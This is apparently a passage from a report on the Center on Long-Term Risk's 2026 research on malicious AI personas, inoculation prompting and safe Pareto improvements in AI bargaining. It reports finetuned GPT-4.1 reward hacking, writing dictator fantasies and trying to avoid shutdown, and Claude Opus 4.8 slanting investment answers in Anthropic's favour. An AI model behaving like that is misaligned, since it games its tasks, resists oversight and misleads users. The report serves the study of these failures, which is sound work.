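Later experiments found similar effects from much milder training. Taylor and four colleagues finetuned models on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems, but GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about becoming a dictator and tried to avoid being shut down. In a CLR case study, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after being trained only to express unpopular tastes in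 areas such as music and architecture.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit these side effects. During finetuning, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then leave it out when they use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, the training is less likely to change the model's general character.

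In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tried that instruction on three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment in each case, but the models still learned the narrow task, so a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The method therefore works for separating the two traits but would not satisfy someone who wanted safe code. Tan and colleagues also found that a later instruction such as "You write insecure code" could bring the misalignment back, and they could not explain why.

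CLR researchers have since found other weaknesses. In 2026 Maxime Riché and Warncke reported that a model may learn to show a trait only when the training instruction is present. The method can then appear to work better than it does, because the test looks different from the training. Varying the instruction's wording between examples reduced this problem, but it brought back some of the unwanted traits along with the wanted ones. Anthropic nevertheless found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that results from it.

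### Why malicious personas matter for s-risks

Misaligned AI systems could differ greatly in how much suffering they cause. One indifferent to people might kill everyone to get resources, while a sadistic or spiteful one might keep people alive to hurt them. Warncke points out that powerful humans with such traits have caused a great deal of suffering. He thinks similar traits in powerful AI systems could lead to outcomes much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

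CLR's previous agenda for experiments, from 2024, was about measuring traits that make s-risks more likely, with a focus on conflict. The persona agenda is more about how these traits arise and how to steer them. It also covers AI systems that want to cause suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict, so sadism and a desire to punish are more important to it.

Warncke studies personas partly because nobody knows what future systems will look like. He could not identify one likely path to catastrophe and work backwards from it, so he looked for research that would be useful in many scenarios. This is sensible, but it makes the research less specific to s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* argues that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both existential risks and s-risks. AI companies therefore have their own reasons to prevent such personas,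 which weakens CLR's usual argument that few other people are working on the problem.

Some of the research was only loosely connected to malice. For example, Warncke contributed to a study led by Truthful AI on how models' own values influence their answers without the user being told. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when a user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI, a bias that could mislead people.

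In July 2026 CLR announced that it had recently decided to narrow the agenda to malevolent personas and would soon share an updated version. This returns CLR to malevolence, a priority from 2021 that it can now study through experiments. CLR has also investigated whether training AI systems on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss makes them spiteful in other situations, but it had not published this work by the end of 2025.

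The published experiments show that developers can produce a malicious character in an AI system by accident, which makes the danger more credible than it was when CLR had only theoretical arguments. None of them shows that such a character would survive in a system powerful enough to pose an s-risk.

### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's other agenda, on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), is about conflict between AI systems. SPIs are changes to how agents bargain. They are "safe" because they leave no agent worse off, whatever the agents' original strategies were. Surrogate goals are one example.

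In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two agents negotiating over the values of a powerful successor AI. Agent A demands a 50% share, while agent B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. With a safe Pareto improvement, both agents would keep their demands but agree in advance that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using a doomsday device.

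Suppose each percentage point of influence is worth 1 unit, the device would make each side lose 100 units, and a takeover attempt is worth 30 units to each on average. The SPI then gives each agent 30 units instead of a loss of 100. It changes nothing if their demands are compatible. Unlike Clifton's earlier proposal, it also doesn't require the agents to agree on a fair share.

However, agents may demand more once a clash becomes less harmful. Suppose fear of the device would have made A give in and take 20 units. With the SPI, A can refuse and expect 30, while B gets 30 instead of 80. B therefore has reason to agree only if A will demand the same as it would have if B had not taken part. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence.

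Agents might also disagree about which SPI to use, and end up with another bargaining problem. In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé gave conditions under which agents would each choose the same SPI. This SPI would leave every agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely, which in the example means at least 20 units for A and 50 for B. But the results assume that the agents commit independently and can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni now wants to know whether the results hold without these assumptions. He also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it invites exploitation.

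Other researchers have looked for commitments that are easier to verify. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines promises that other players can check afterwards by observing the game. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

### The agenda of April 2026

DiGiovanni accepts that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help. He argues for working on them anyway because the conflicts they could prevent would be so harmful, and because people or early AI systems might accidentally rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no one would be left to approve a surrogate goal. An exception for this case would avoid the problem at little risk.

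At the end of 2025 CLR planned to turn its ideas into concrete requests to AI companies. It discussed them with outside researchers at a workshop in February 2026, where participants said that the concepts needed clarifying and that researchers should test models for clearly bad behaviour. The agenda CLR published in April reflects this advice and has three parts:

- **Evaluations.** The researchers look for unmistakable errors by current models, such as recommending a commitment that needlessly rules out SPIs, or giving a wrong answer about whether something is an SPI.
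- **Conceptual research.** They study when agents would choose SPIs and what might prevent them from doing so. They also plan to write a case for AI companies to keep the option open where this is cheap.
- **Research automation.** They are building a benchmark to find out which parts of this research they can safely hand over to AI assistants. DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

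These steps are more modest than the requests CLR had planned. DiGiovanni thinks clear errors may turn up in only a small fraction of bargaining situations, and he shares Clifton's uncertainty about how much current models reveal about later ones. He also warns that trying to keep AI systems from ruling out SPIs could have large harmful side effects. The evaluations therefore focus on narrow errors, and he doesn't propose changing how models bargain in general.

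By July CLR had published a short report on its first evaluations and was building the benchmark, but it wrote that "our very limited capacity on this agenda" was holding back progress. It responded with a four-week online course in August, which took five to seven hours a week and could lead to a short paid project. The course would also help CLR assess candidates, as it planned to hire SPI researchers.

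### The organisation in late 2026

The SPI team was small. The staff list that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in November lists only one colleague for DiGiovanni in conceptual research, Paul Knott, whose interests range from near-term AI risks to parallel universes.

| Group | People | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Management and operations | Tristan Cook, Santeri Tani, Sarah Tyers | Running the charity and its research community |
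| Conceptual research | Anthony DiGiovanni, Paul Knott | SPIs, macrostrategy |
| Empirical research | Niels Warncke, Maxime Riché, Vili Kohonen, Anton Gonzalvez-Hawthorne | How language models acquire traits, and how to detect and reduce misalignment |
| Research affiliates | James Faville, John Massey, Matthew Hampton, Niki Dupuis | AI conflict, macrostrategy, scenarios for AI progress |
| Summer research fellows | Eight people | Six on personas, one on SPIs, one on s-risk macrostrategy |

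CLR made only some of the appointments it had planned for 2026. Kohonen joined in June and Gonzalvez-Hawthorne was on the staff by November, when Tani was managing the research community. The conceptual team still had no new member, as DiGiovanni and Knott had both worked at CLR since at least 2024. The empirical team also lost some capacity. Tan began a sabbatical with another organisation in May and was no longer on the staff list in November.

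The research affiliates programme, which began in June, partly makes up for the small size of CLR's conceptual team. Affiliates work independently on s-risk topics, including new agendas outside CLR's current focus and ways to speed up conceptual research. Faville, who used to do community building at CLR, studies AI conflict and interactions between agents with no causal contact. Massey focuses particularly on challenging existing interventions. Hampton, who studied strategic readiness as a fellow in 2025, now works on macrostrategy.

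As of late November, CLR had not published an annual review of 2026, and the latest update on its website was from July. By early December, DiGiovanni had written plans for the SPI agenda in 2027, but he expected that expert feedback might change them.

### Is AI conflict still the main subject?

CLR has changed how it describes its work. In its review of 2025, it wrote that its research was mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. By August 2026, it put "harmful propensities in AI systems" first and cooperation failures between them second, and its current mission statement lists them in the same order.

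The staff numbers fit the new wording. Four of CLR's six researchers are on the empirical team, and six of the eight summer fellows worked on personas. In 2022, most of the research effort went to AI conflict. The two subjects overlap, because a spiteful AI may reject a deal that would benefit both sides. CLR also still calls Clifton's 2020 agenda influential, especially for its work on SPIs. But most of CLR's researchers no longer work mainly on conflict, and the decision to concentrate on malevolent personas will probably move the empirical team further away from it.
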